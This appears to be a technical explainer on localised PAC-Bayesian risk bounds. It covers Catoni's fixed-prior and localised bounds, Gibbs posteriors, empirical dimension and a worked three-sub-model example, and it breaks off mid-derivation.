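# Localised PAC-Bayesian bounds: risk guarantees that depend on the complexity of each sub-model

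## Risk, sub-models, priors and posteriors

PAC-Bayesian bounds are inequalities from statistical learning theory that limit a predictor's error rate on new examples, using quantities computed from the examples in hand. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with a probability fixed in advance, say 99 per cent, and up to a stated margin. "Bayesian" refers to two probability distributions over predictors, a prior and a posterior, which play much the same roles as in Bayesian statistics, although the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is accurate. The margin grows with the distance between the two distributions. Localised bounds, mainly the work of the mathematician Olivier Catoni, reduce that distance by replacing the prior with one that favours predictors of low risk. When the predictors fall into several families of different size, a further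 step gives each family a margin that depends on its own complexity.

### The sample and the two risks

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, starts from a sample of N independent labelled examples. Each example pairs a pattern, such as a digital image, with a label from a finite list, such as the digit that the image shows. Labels may be noisy, so the same pattern can have different labels in different examples. A predictor f_θ is a rule, identified by the parameter θ, that assigns a label to every pattern. The set Θ of all parameters is a union of sub-models Θ_m, such as one for linear rules that use four measurements of the pattern and another for linear rules that use forty-nine.

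The risk R(θ) of a predictor θ is the probability that it errs on a new example, and its empirical risk r(θ) is the fraction of the N sample examples on which it errs. The user can compute r but wants to know R.

If a predictor θ is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, its empirical risk r(θ) is close to its risk R(θ). The empirical risk is then an average of N independent zero-or-one outcomes with mean R(θ), so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, gives R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √(log(1/ε)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − ε. (All logarithms are natural.) At N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.048.

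However, learning algorithms choose a predictor because it does well on the sample, so the argument for a predictor fixed in advance no longer holds. If a hundred predictors each have a risk of 0.25 and make independent errors, the best of them will typically have an empirical risk of about 0.216 on 1,000 examples. With ten thousand such predictors, the lowest empirical risk falls to about 0.20, but that predictor's true risk is still 0.25. Formally, Catoni notes that once the chosen parameter θ̂ depends on the sample, R(θ̂) is no longer the expectation of r(θ̂), and r(θ̂) is no longer an average of independent variables.

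The usual remedy is a margin that holds for every predictor at once, and hence for whichever one the user picks. For a finite class of M predictors, the probability that at least one of the M inequalities fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) gives the resulting margin as √(log(M/ε)/(2N)). It is 0.068 for a hundred predictors and 0.083 for ten thousand, both large enough to cover the gap in the example above.

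### Why one penalty for the whole class is wasteful

An infinite class needs another measure of size than M. The classical one is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension h, the largest number of points that the predictors in a class can split in all 2^h possible ways. Linear rules on n measurements have h = n + 1. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, states that with probability at least 1 − ε, for all predictors in the class together,

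R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( [h (log(2N/h) + 1) + log(1/ε)] / N ).

Consider a class made of two sub-models, the linear rules on four measurements (h = 5) and those on forty-nine (h = 50), where the second contains the first. Suppose a rule on four measurements errs on 20 per cent of 1,000 examples. If the user treats the class as a single block, its VC dimension is 50, the margin at ε = 0.01 is 0.489, and the guarantee for the small rule is R ≤ 0.689, which is worse than tossing a coin. The margin is this large only because the class also contains more complicated rules.

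The user can instead apply the inequality to each sub-model separately, with half of the failure probability for each. This adds only log 2, about 0.69, to the numerator under the root. The margin becomes 0.201 for the small sub-model and 0.490 for the large one, and the small rule now has a guarantee of 0.401. Vapnik notes that the inequality is loose when the risk is well below one half, so neither figure is a good estimate of the true risk. The comparison still holds, since the looseness affects both sub-models and the saving comes from the split.

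Vapnik turned the split into a method, structural risk minimisation. The user arranges the predictors in nested subsets of growing VC dimension, minimises the empirical risk within each, and keeps the subset with the smallest "guaranteed risk", the sum of the empirical risk and the margin. As the subsets grow, the empirical risk falls and the margin rises. On handwritten and printed digits from US mail, with 9,709 training examples, a five-layer neural network trained on empirical risk alone misclassified 5.1 per cent of the test examples, and two methods based on structural risk minimisation reduced the error of the same architecture to 4.1 and 3.95 per cent. Catoni adopts Vapnik's family of sub-models for a further reason. Inference requires some restriction, and it is more realistic to restrict the rules, which the statistician chooses, than the distribution of the data, which the statistician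 mostly does not control.

### From a count of predictors to a prior

The VC dimension still gives every predictor in a subset the same margin. A finer scheme gives each predictor its own share of the failure probability. After Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, had opened the way, McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, did this with a prior π, a probability distribution over predictors that the user fixes before seeing the sample. For a class that one can list, with probability at least 1 − ε, every predictor satisfies

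R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( [log(1/π(θ)) + log(1/ε)] / (2N) ).

At N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.051 for a predictor that holds half of the prior weight and 0.096 for one that holds a millionth. A prior that puts weight on predictors that turn out to fit gives tight guarantees. If the prior knowledge behind it is wrong, the guarantees are loose but still valid.

This inequality is useless for a continuous class, because each single predictor typically has prior weight zero, which makes the margin infinite. The solution is to consider distributions over predictors instead of single predictors. A posterior ρ is a probability distribution over predictors that may depend on the sample in any way; it need not come from Bayes' rule. We write ρ(r) for the average of r under ρ, and likewise for other functions. Then ρ(R) is the error rate that a user obtains by drawing a fresh predictor from ρ for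 each new example. Using a posterior loses less generality than it may seem to. Catoni points out that a posterior confined to a narrow neighbourhood of an ordinary estimator θ̂ will classify all but a few doubtful patterns as θ̂ does.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

K(ρ, π) = the average under ρ of log(dρ/dπ),

where dρ/dπ is the density, the factor by which ρ multiplies the prior weight at each predictor. The divergence is infinite if ρ gives weight to a set to which π gives none. Suppose that π spreads its weight equally over a million predictors. A posterior that sits on one of them has K = log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. One that spreads equally over 100,000 of them has a density of 10 on each and K = log 10 ≈ 2.3. A posterior that leaves many predictors in play is therefore cheap. The divergence is not symmetric, so K(ρ, π) and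 K(π, ρ) usually differ.

K(ρ, π) is also never negative, and the rest of the theory relies on this. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, so −K(ρ, π) = ρ[log(dπ/dρ)] ≤ ρ[dπ/dρ − 1] ≤ 0. Equality holds only if the density dπ/dρ is 1 everywhere, that is, ρ = π.

With this divergence, McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, extended the guarantee to all posteriors on any class, continuous ones included. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives it the form

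ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + √( [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε) + log N + 2] / (2N − 1) ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − ε for every ρ simultaneously. In the example with a million predictors, the posterior on 100,000 of them has a margin of 0.089, against 0.096 for a single one under the earlier inequality. The gain is modest because the new formula contains an extra log N + 2, about 8.9 here, and only a widely spread posterior makes up for it.

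### The duality lemma and the Gibbs distribution

Behind these bounds, and behind the sharper ones that Catoni proved, stands an identity about the KL divergence. According to Alquier, Kullback knew it for finite classes and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case. For any bounded function h of the predictor,

log π[exp(h)] = sup over ρ of { ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) }.

The proof uses one special distribution, the Gibbs distribution π_exp(h), which is the prior reweighted by exp(h). Its density with respect to π is exp(h)/π[exp(h)], where the denominator makes the total weight equal to 1. Take any ρ with finite K(ρ, π). Since dρ/dπ_exp(h) equals dρ/dπ divided by the Gibbs density,

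log(dρ/dπ_exp(h)) = log(dρ/dπ) − h + log π[exp(h)].

Average both sides under ρ. The left side becomes K(ρ, π_exp(h)), the last term is a constant, and rearranging gives

log π[exp(h)] = ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) + K(ρ, π_exp(h)).

The final term is never negative, so ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) cannot exceed log π[exp(h)]. This term is zero exactly when ρ = π_exp(h), so only the Gibbs distribution attains the supremum. A posterior with infinite K(ρ, π) makes ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) minus infinity, so it does not affect the supremum. The identity is stronger than the lemma because it also shows that any other ρ falls short of the supremum by exactly its divergence from the Gibbs distribution.

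Two choices of h explain why the lemma matters for learning. The first is h = λ(R − r), with λ a positive number. It yields

λ[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] ≤ K(ρ, π) + log π[exp(λ(R − r))]

for every ρ at once, including one that the user settled on after a long search through the sample. The posterior appears on the right only through K(ρ, π). The other term involves the prior alone, and because the prior does not depend on the sample, the calculation for a fixed predictor is enough to control it. Catoni's bound for a fixed prior follows from there.

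The second choice is h = −λr. Maximising −λρ(r) − K(ρ, π) is the same as minimising ρ(r) + K(ρ, π)/λ, which trades off fit to the sample against distance from the prior. By the lemma, the minimiser is the Gibbs distribution π_exp(−λr). It reweights the prior in proportion to exp(−λr(θ)), so predictors with fewer errors on the sample gain weight relative to the others. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula describes a system of particles with energy r and inverse temperature λ. At λ = 0 the Gibbs distribution is the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the lowest empirical risk. McAllester arrived at the same family from his square-root bound, which some Gibbs distribution minimises when the class is finite.

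Three predictors are enough to see the trade-off in numbers. Let the prior weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, let the empirical risks be 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, so that the prior happens to favour the worst predictor, and take λ = 20. Then h = −20r takes the values −6, −5 and −4, and

π[exp(h)] = 0.5e⁻⁶ + 0.3e⁻⁵ + 0.2e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.00692, with logarithm −4.973.

Dividing the three terms of the sum by their total gives the Gibbs weights 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The table compares this distribution with three other posteriors.

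| Posterior weights | ρ(r) | K(ρ, π) | ρ(h) − K(ρ, π) | Shortfall K(ρ, π_exp(h)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the prior) | 0.2650 | 0 | −5.300 | 0.327 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.2500 | 0.070 | −5.070 | 0.097 |
| 0, 0, 1 (best predictor only) | 0.2000 | 1.609 | −5.609 | 0.637 |
| 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 (Gibbs) | 0.2325 | 0.323 | −4.973 | 0 |

In each row the last two columns add up to −4.973, as the identity requires. Putting all the weight on the best predictor gives the worst of the four values. Compared with the Gibbs distribution, it lowers the empirical risk by 0.0325 but raises K(ρ, π)/λ by 0.064. The balance depends on λ. At λ = 100 the Gibbs distribution itself gives the third predictor 99 per cent of the weight, and at λ = 2 it is still close to the prior, with weights 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227.

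### Three sub-models

The same tools apply to a union of sub-models once the prior has two levels: weights μ(m) over the sub-models, and within each sub-model a prior π_m over its predictors. Alquier describes this construction for sub-models that do not overlap, with the overall prior π = Σ μ(m)π_m. If a posterior ρ lives entirely inside Θ_m, its density with respect to π is its density with respect to π_m divided by μ(m), and therefore

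K(ρ, π) = log(1/μ(m)) + K(ρ, π_m).

The first term is the penalty for singling out the sub-model, and the second depends only on that sub-model. With three sub-models of equal weight, the first term is log 3, about 1.10, whichever one the user selects.

A running example has three such sub-models, a sample of N = 1,000 and a confidence level of 99 per cent, so ε = 0.01.

| Sub-model | Prior weight | Minimum empirical risk | Errors on the sample | Empirical dimension |
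|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.25 | 250 | 5 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.20 | 200 | 10 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.195 | 195 | 50 |

The figures for B come from Catoni's numerical illustrations. A is smaller and cruder, and C is much larger. The empirical dimension counts effective parameters, which are roughly the independent directions in which moving away from the sub-model's best predictor raises the empirical risk. It depends on the sample and on the prior inside the sub-model, and it can be much smaller than the rules' formal number of parameters.

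A user who looked only at the sample errors would pick C, which makes five fewer errors than B in a thousand. But the error count of a fixed predictor with risk 0.20 has a standard deviation of about thirteen across samples of this size, and C has forty more effective parameters than B with which to fit this noise. B makes fifty fewer errors than A, nearly four times that standard deviation, with only five more parameters.

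## Catoni's bound with a fixed prior

Choosing between A, B and C requires a margin for each, which Catoni's bound with a fixed prior provides. Localisation later shrinks one term of this bound. The bound's proof has four steps: an exact calculation for one predictor, an average over the prior, the duality lemma, and Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative variable with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε.

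### The error count of one predictor

Fix a predictor θ with risk R(θ) and a positive number λ. The quantity exp(−λr(θ)) is a product of N factors, one for each example. A factor equals exp(−λ/N) if the predictor errs on that example and 1 if it does not, so its mean is 1 − (1 − e^(−λ/N))R(θ). The examples are independent, and the mean of the product is therefore the product of the means:

E[exp(−λr(θ))] = [1 − (1 − e^(−λ/N))R(θ)]^N.

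Catoni rewrites the right side with the function

Φ_a(p) = −log(1 − (1 − e^(−a))p)/a,

which turns it into exp(−λΦ_{λ/N}(R(θ))). Dividing by this number, which is not random, gives

E[exp{λ[Φ_{λ/N}(R(θ)) − r(θ)]}] = 1.

If the examples are independent but come from different distributions, R(θ) is the average of their error probabilities. The equality then becomes an upper bound of 1, which is enough for the later steps.

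For a > 0, Φ_a is increasing and convex and maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. It lies a little below p, and the gap vanishes as a goes to zero. Its inverse is Φ_a⁻¹(q) = (1 − e^(−aq))/(1 − e^(−a)). Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − ε,

R(θ) ≤ Φ_{λ/N}⁻¹( r(θ) + log(1/ε)/λ ).

The best λ for a single predictor depends only on R(θ), which is unknown but not random. The inequality therefore holds at the best λ with probability 1 − ε, and the inequality at that λ implies it at every other λ. The user can thus minimise over λ, and the bound still holds with probability 1 − ε. For N = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and r(θ) = 0.2, Catoni obtains R(θ) ≤ 0.2402, at λ = 234. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248, which is looser because it allows for the largest variance that a zero-or-one outcome can have, 0.25, whereas an error with probability 0.2 has variance 0.16. Earlier versions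 of Catoni's work used a Bernstein inequality, which accounts for the variance approximately. Catoni found the exact formula simpler and tighter.

### From one predictor to every posterior

Write U(θ) for λ[Φ_{λ/N}(R(θ)) − r(θ)]. Since the prior π does not depend on the sample, one can swap the average over predictors with the average over samples, and E[π[exp(U)]] ≤ 1 follows. The duality lemma turns π[exp(U)] into the exponential of the supremum of ρ(U) − K(ρ, π). Because Φ is convex, Φ_{λ/N}(ρ(R)) is at most the average of Φ_{λ/N}(R) under ρ. Together these steps give

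E[ exp sup over ρ { λ[Φ_{λ/N}(ρ(R)) − ρ(r)] − K(ρ, π) } ] ≤ 1.

The supremum sits inside the expectation, so the inequality also covers posteriors that depend on the sample. One more use of Markov's inequality yields Catoni's bound. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ Φ_{λ/N}⁻¹( ρ(r) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/λ )

= ( 1 − exp{−[λρ(r) + K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/N} ) / ( 1 − e^(−λ/N) ).

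Inside Φ⁻¹, the term ρ(r) measures the fit to the sample, K(ρ, π)/λ is the penalty for moving away from the prior, and log(1/ε)/λ is the penalty for higher confidence. Both penalties shrink as λ grows. However, Φ⁻¹ multiplies the sum of the three terms by at most λ/(N(1 − e^(−λ/N))), which grows with λ, so a good λ balances the two effects. When N = 1,000, this factor is 1.12 at λ = 234 and 1.39 at λ = 693.

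Alquier runs the same proof with Hoeffding's inequality in the first step, which gives

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λ/(8N) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/λ.

This form is easier to read, but its λ/(8N) term does not depend on the empirical risk, whereas Catoni's form adapts to it. When ρ(r) = 0, letting λ go to infinity gives the bound 1 − exp{−[K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)]/N}. For a predictor that has a millionth of the prior weight and makes no errors on 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.018, while McAllester's square-root margin is 0.096.

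Treating Φ exactly helps less at more ordinary risks. Catoni compares two bounds on the average of ρ(R) over samples, both without the log(1/ε) term. With N = 1,000, an average empirical risk of 0.2 and an average divergence of 10, a version that keeps Φ gives 0.2604 and a more classical one in Vapnik's style gives 0.2622. Neither bound is a guarantee for the user's own sample. Adding log(1/ε) to obtain one at 99 per cent confidence raises the first figure to about 0.274, provided that the user fixed λ near 427 beforehand.

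All these bounds concern ρ(R), the expected risk when a new predictor is drawn from ρ for each example. Catoni also bounds the risk of a single predictor θ drawn from ρ and kept for all examples. This bound has the same form, with r(θ) in place of ρ(r) and log(dρ/dπ)(θ) in place of its average under ρ, K(ρ, π). It holds with probability 1 − ε over both the sample and the draw of θ, but only for a single rule for choosing ρ, not for all posteriors at once.

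Alquier (2008), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers*, obtained a similar exact identity for general losses, not just error counts, by cutting off large values.

### The integral over temperature

For a fixed λ, the posterior enters the bound only through λρ(r) + K(ρ, π). By the duality lemma, the Gibbs distribution π_exp(−λr) minimises this sum, and the minimum is −log π[exp(−λr)]. The Gibbs posterior therefore has the guarantee

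π_exp(−λr)(R) ≤ Φ_{λ/N}⁻¹( {−log π[exp(−λr)] + log(1/ε)}/λ ).

The number π[exp(−λr)] is the normalising constant of the Gibbs distribution. To see what it measures, differentiate −log π[exp(−βr)] with respect to β. The derivative is π[r exp(−βr)]/π[exp(−βr)], which is the mean empirical risk under π_exp(−βr). At β = 0 the logarithm is zero, so

−log π[exp(−λr)] = ∫₀^λ π_exp(−βr)(r) dβ,

or equivalently π[exp(−λr)] = exp{−∫₀^λ π_exp(−βr)(r) dβ}.

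The integral divided by λ is the average of the mean empirical risk along the path from the prior (β = 0) to the posterior (β = λ). In the earlier example with three predictors and λ = 20, the mean empirical risk falls from 0.265 to 0.2325, and its average along the path is 4.973/20 = 0.2487. This average exceeds the final value by K(ρ, π)/λ, about 0.016. The bound for the Gibbs posterior is therefore raised by the poor predictors that dominate the early part of the path.

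The identity holds for the true risk as well, and Catoni uses it to show that the method learns. On average over samples, the risk of the Gibbs posterior satisfies

E[π_exp(−λr)(R)] ≤ ( ∫₀^λ π_exp(−βR)(R) dβ ) / ( N(1 − e^(−λ/N)) ).

As N grows, the right side approaches the lowest risk in the class if λ goes to infinity while λ/N goes to zero.

### The empirical dimension

The integral becomes explicit once one knows how fast the mean empirical risk falls along the path. Let r* be the minimum empirical risk, ignoring sets of predictors with prior weight zero. Catoni defines the empirical dimension as

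d_e = sup over β ≥ 0 of β[π_exp(−βr)(r) − r*].

By this definition the mean empirical risk at β is at most r* + d_e/β. That is useless for β below d_e, where d_e/β exceeds 1, but there the excess over r* is at most 1 anyway. For λ ≥ d_e, integrating the smaller of the two limits gives

∫₀^λ π_exp(−βr)(r) dβ ≤ λr* + d_e + d_e log(λ/d_e) = λr* + d_e log(eλ/d_e).

The bound for the Gibbs posterior then reads

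π_exp(−λr)(R) ≤ Φ_{λ/N}⁻¹( r* + (d_e/λ) log(eλ/d_e) + log(1/ε)/λ ).

The complexity term is the dimension multiplied by a logarithm. The logarithm comes from the part of the path from β = d_e to β = λ, where each doubling of β adds d_e log 2. Once β is within a constant factor of λ, the distribution is already concentrated near the good predictors, and the rest of the path adds only a multiple of d_e. A localised prior avoids the logarithm by starting the path there.

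The empirical dimension is always finite, because r takes only finitely many values. Catoni proves that d_e ≤ −log π(r = r*), where π(r = r*) is the prior weight of the predictors that attain the minimum. For a million equally weighted predictors this is at most 13.8. A class of two-label rules with VC dimension h can label N patterns in at most (eN/h)^h ways, so if the prior gives the best rule's labelling at least an average share of the weight, d_e ≤ h log(eN/h). For the linear rules on four measurements, with h = 5 and N = 1,000, d_e is therefore at most 31.5. If a rule errs on 20 per cent of the sample and the prior puts half its weight on each of the two linear sub-models, using 31.5 as the divergence in Catoni's bound gives 0.322, compared with 0.401 from Vapnik's inequality. The improvement depends on the condition on the prior, which Vapnik's inequality does not need.

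### What the dimension counts

In a smooth problem, each parameter adds one half to the limit of β times the mean excess risk. Suppose the true risk has an isolated minimum R* and is approximately quadratic in n parameters around it, with positive curvature in every direction. For large β, the Gibbs distribution π_exp(−βR) is then close to a Gaussian with variance 1/(βc) in a direction with curvature c. The mean excess risk from that direction is half the curvature times the variance, or 1/(2β), which depends on neither the curvature nor the prior density. Summing over the n directions gives an excess risk close to n/(2β), so β times the excess risk tends to n/2 as β grows. Catoni states this limit for a smooth risk on a compact set, with finitely many such minima in its interior and a prior with a smooth density. An empirical dimension of 10 therefore corresponds roughly to 20 smooth parameters.

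The correspondence is only rough, because d_e is a supremum over all β and concerns the empirical risk, which changes in steps of 1/N. An ill-placed prior can also make d_e much larger. Suppose a millionth of the prior weight lies on predictors with empirical risk 0.20 and the rest on predictors with empirical risk 0.50. Then d_e is about 10.5, however few parameters the predictors have, because the Gibbs distribution puts little weight on the better predictors until β is large.

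The count of one half per parameter also fails when many parameter values define the same predictor, as in neural networks. The risk then reaches its minimum on a whole curve or surface instead of at a point. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers these models and measures their complexity by the real log canonical threshold, written s here. Up to logarithmic factors, the prior weight of the parameters whose risk lies within t of the minimum shrinks like t^s as t goes to zero. In the smooth case these parameters fill a small ellipsoid of volume proportional to t^(n/2), so s = n/2. In general s is at most n/2. Since −log π[exp(−β(R − R*))] grows like s log β, its derivative in β, the mean excess risk, is close to s/β, and s replaces n/2 in Catoni's limit.

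Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, proved a finite-sample bound in terms of s. They assume that the excess loss of a predictor over the best one fluctuates little when its excess risk is small. More precisely, for small ω, the mean of exp{ω(excess loss − excess risk)} is at most exp{ω²L · (excess risk)/2} for some constant L. With probability at least 1 − ε, the mean excess risk of the Gibbs posterior with λ = ωN is then at most

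2/[(1 − ωL/2)ωN] · [ s log N − (m − 1) log log N + log(2/ε) + C₀ ],

where m is a positive integer attached to the threshold and C₀ does not depend on N. To prove it, they bound the true risk by the empirical risk and the empirical risk by the true one, which leaves only an integral of exp(−βR) for singular learning theory to evaluate. The logarithm of N survives because the prior is still fixed.

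Their simplest example has three parameters and excess risk (x² + y²)z². The threshold is 1/2 instead of 3/2 because the whole plane z = 0 minimises the risk and, near almost every point of the plane, only moving off the plane increases the risk. For a ReLU network (whose units output zero for negative inputs) trained on squared error, s is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function, however large the trained network is.

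Matrix completion means recovering a large low-rank matrix from some of its entries. If a 1,000 × 20 matrix of true rank 2 is modelled as a product of two factors with inner dimension 10, the factors have 10,200 parameters. Half of that is 5,100, whereas Wang and Yang's formula gives s = 1,090.

The constant C₀ limits the practical value of these figures. In the matrix completion theorem, it can be of the order of the squared inner dimension times the sum of the two side lengths, which is 102,000 here, times a further logarithm. With a million observations, s log N is about 15,000, so the constant may well dominate. The threshold also depends on the unknown true rank. The theorem describes how the risk falls with N, but it does not give users a number to report, as Catoni's empirical dimension can.

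### The three sub-models at λ = 693

The running example uses λ = 693, for which 1 − e^(−λ/N) is almost exactly one half. Within each sub-model, the posterior is the Gibbs distribution built from that sub-model's own prior. Choosing one sub-model adds log 3 to the divergence, so log 3 + log 100 = 5.7 is added to the complexity term in each row.

| Sub-model | Minimum empirical risk | Empirical dimension | d_e log(eλ/d_e) | Bound on the risk |
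|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 5 | 29.7 | 0.377 |
| B | 0.20 | 10 | 52.4 | 0.357 |
| C | 0.195 | 50 | 181.5 | 0.551 |

For B, the exponent in the bound is (693 × 0.20 + 52.4 + 5.7)/1,000 = 0.197. Then 1 − e^(−0.197) = 0.179, and dividing by one half gives a bound of 0.357. The Hoeffding version gives 0.370 at the same λ.

B has the lowest bound, and C has by far the highest, although it makes the fewest errors on the sample. Choosing among three sub-models adds little to B's bound, which would have been 0.355 if B had been the only one. If B's complexity term were its dimension, 10, instead of 52.4, the bound would drop to 0.286. The logarithm in that term therefore accounts for 0.071 of the 0.157 by which the bound exceeds B's minimum empirical risk.

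### Choosing λ after seeing the sample

The value 693 is close to the best λ for B. For A the best λ is near 525 and gives 0.373, and for C it is near 1,250 and gives 0.517. The bound holds only for a λ fixed in advance, so a user cannot pick λ after computing these figures. Minimising over λ was valid for a single predictor because the best value depended only on the true risk. With a posterior, the best value depends on ρ(r) and K(ρ, π), which vary with the sample, and the bound fails on a different small set of samples for each λ. Alquier adds that a poor λ loosens the bound and may also worsen the actual performance of the Gibbs posterior, which itself depends on λ.

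Catoni's remedy is to allow only the values α⁰, α¹, α², …, for some α > 1, and to divide the failure probability among them. The value α^k receives the share ε/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and these shares add up to ε. With probability at least 1 − ε, the bound then holds for all posteriors and all k at once:

ρ(R) ≤ inf over k of Φ_{λ/N}⁻¹( ρ(r) + [K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε) + log((k + 1)(k + 2))]/λ ), with λ = α^k.

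The user may now choose k by looking at the data. The extra term grows only like 2 log log λ. The loss from missing the ideal λ is also limited, because some allowed value always lies between λ/α and λ and Φ_{λ/N}⁻¹(q) increases with λ. Catoni deduces a bound for every λ above 1, in which the complexity and confidence terms carry an extra factor α, and then inserts an approximately optimal value,

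λ = √( 2Nα[K(ρ, π) + log(1/ε)] / (ρ(r)[1 − ρ(r)]) ).

For B, powers of two give a bound of 0.371, at λ = 1,024, compared with 0.357 for a lucky guess of λ = 693. Powers of 1.1 give 0.370, which is hardly better, because they come closer to the best λ but raise the extra term from 4.9 to 8.5.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) describes a variant that keeps only the powers of e between 1 and N. This reduces the extra term to log(1 + log N), about 2.1 at N = 1,000, in exchange for a constant factor of e. Such grids work best when there is a formula for the optimal λ, as there is in Catoni's case. Where no formula exists, the same paper proposes dividing the possible samples into groups, for example by the size of K(ρ, π). Each group gets a suitable λ, fixed in advance, and the failure probability is shared among the groups.

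## One model with a localised prior

With a fixed prior, the path from prior to posterior turns sub-model B's empirical dimension of 10 into a complexity term of 52.4. A prior that already favours good predictors would shorten this path. Catoni builds such a prior from the true risk R, which the user does not know, and then removes R from the result. The construction starts with a single model, such as B.

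### The best prior for the average bound

The search for a better prior is easiest in the version of Catoni's bound that holds on average over samples. Write E for that average. For any λ > 0 and any prior π,

E[ρ(R)] ≤ Φ_{λ/N}⁻¹( E[ρ(r)] + E[K(ρ, π)]/λ ).

Only the divergence term depends on the prior. Let ρ̄ = E[ρ] be the average posterior, which is the distribution of the predictor that results from drawing a fresh sample and then a predictor from the posterior ρ. The density dρ/dπ is the product of dρ/dρ̄ and dρ̄/dπ, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum under ρ and then over samples gives

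E[K(ρ, π)] = E[K(ρ, ρ̄)] + K(ρ̄, π).

The first term on the right does not involve π. The second is zero if π = ρ̄ and positive otherwise, so the average posterior is the best prior. The remaining term, E[K(ρ, ρ̄)], is the mutual information between the sample and the predictor, a standard measure of how strongly they depend on each other. It is zero if the posterior does not depend on the sample.

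With the same uniform prior over a million predictors, a learning method that always selects a single predictor has K(ρ, π) ≈ 13.8 for every sample. If it only ever selects from the same hundred predictors, each equally often, the mutual information is log 100 ≈ 4.6. The other 9.2 is K(ρ̄, π), which arises because the prior gives weight to 999,900 predictors the method never selects.

With Hoeffding's inequality in place of the exact formula, the average bound becomes E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r)] + λ/(8N) + I/λ, where I is the mutual information. The best λ is √(8NI), and it gives

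E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r)] + √( I/(2N) ).

For N = 1,000, using I = 4.6 gives a margin of 0.048, while using the divergence of 13.8 gives 0.083. According to Alquier, the PAC-Bayesian community missed Catoni's localisation, and researchers later rediscovered a simplified version of it under the name "mutual information bounds".

The user cannot adopt ρ̄ as a prior, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. A more careful fixed prior does not solve the problem either. Catoni considers the case in which the user knows the distribution of the patterns but not of the labels. The user can then compute the probability that two predictors disagree, and the risks of the two never differ by more than this. For each k = 1, 2, …, take the smallest set of predictors such that every predictor in the class disagrees with some member of the set with probability at most 2^(−k). Spread a prior weight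 of 1/(k(k + 1)) equally over that set. The bound for the Gibbs posterior then involves

−log π[exp(−λR)]/λ ≤ min R + min over k of { 2^(−k) + [log(size of set k) + log(k(k + 1))]/λ }.

In a class with n parameters, the size of set k typically grows like 2^(nk). The best k then has 2^(−k) close to n/λ, and the complexity term is about (n/λ) log(eλ/n), ignoring the small contribution of log(k(k + 1)). The same logarithm appears as before because a prior that covers the whole class evenly can put only a little weight near any one predictor.

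Catoni therefore guesses the shape of the average posterior. When ρ is the Gibbs posterior π_exp(−λr), its average over samples should resemble π_exp(−βR) for some β, because the empirical risk r varies around R from sample to sample. Averaging concentrated distributions with different centres gives a less concentrated one, which suggests a β smaller than λ. The localised prior is π_exp(−βR). It is a valid prior because the theorem requires only that the prior not depend on the sample, and the user need not be able to compute it. However, the divergence K(ρ, π_exp(−βR)) contains the unknown R, so a usable bound must replace the divergence with something the user can compute.

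### Removing the unknown risk on average

By the definition of the Gibbs distribution,

K(ρ, π_exp(−βR)) = K(ρ, π) + βρ(R) + log π[exp(−βR)],

and the same formula holds with r in place of R. Subtracting one from the other eliminates K(ρ, π):

K(ρ, π_exp(−βR)) = K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + β[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] + log π[exp(−βR)] − log π[exp(−βr)].

The user can compute the first term on the right. The second is β times the very gap that the bound is meant to control, so it can move to the other side of the inequality. That leaves the logarithm of a ratio of normalising constants. By the duality lemma, log π[exp(−βr)] is a supremum of expressions that are linear in r, and it is therefore a convex function of r. Since E[r] = R, Jensen's inequality gives E[log π[exp(−βr)]] ≥ log π[exp(−βR)]. On average, then, the last two terms together are at most zero, and

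0 ≤ E[K(ρ, π_exp(−βR))] ≤ E[K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))] + βE[ρ(R) − ρ(r)].

The left half is already useful, because it bounds the risk from below. For the upper bound, insert the right half into the average bound with π_exp(−βR) as the prior. Writing p for E[ρ(R)], this gives

λΦ_{λ/N}(p) − βp ≤ E[(λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))].

Because Φ is convex, λΦ_{λ/N}(p) is at least N(1 − e^(−λ/N))p. Whenever 0 < β < N(1 − e^(−λ/N)), every posterior ρ therefore satisfies

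E[ρ(r)] − E[K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))]/β ≤ E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[(λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))] / ( N(1 − e^(−λ/N)) − β ).

This is Catoni's first localised theorem. The divergence is now from the posterior to π_exp(−βr), which the user can compute and which already concentrates on predictors with few errors.

If λ = 2β and ρ is itself π_exp(−βr), the divergence vanishes altogether and, for β < N/2,

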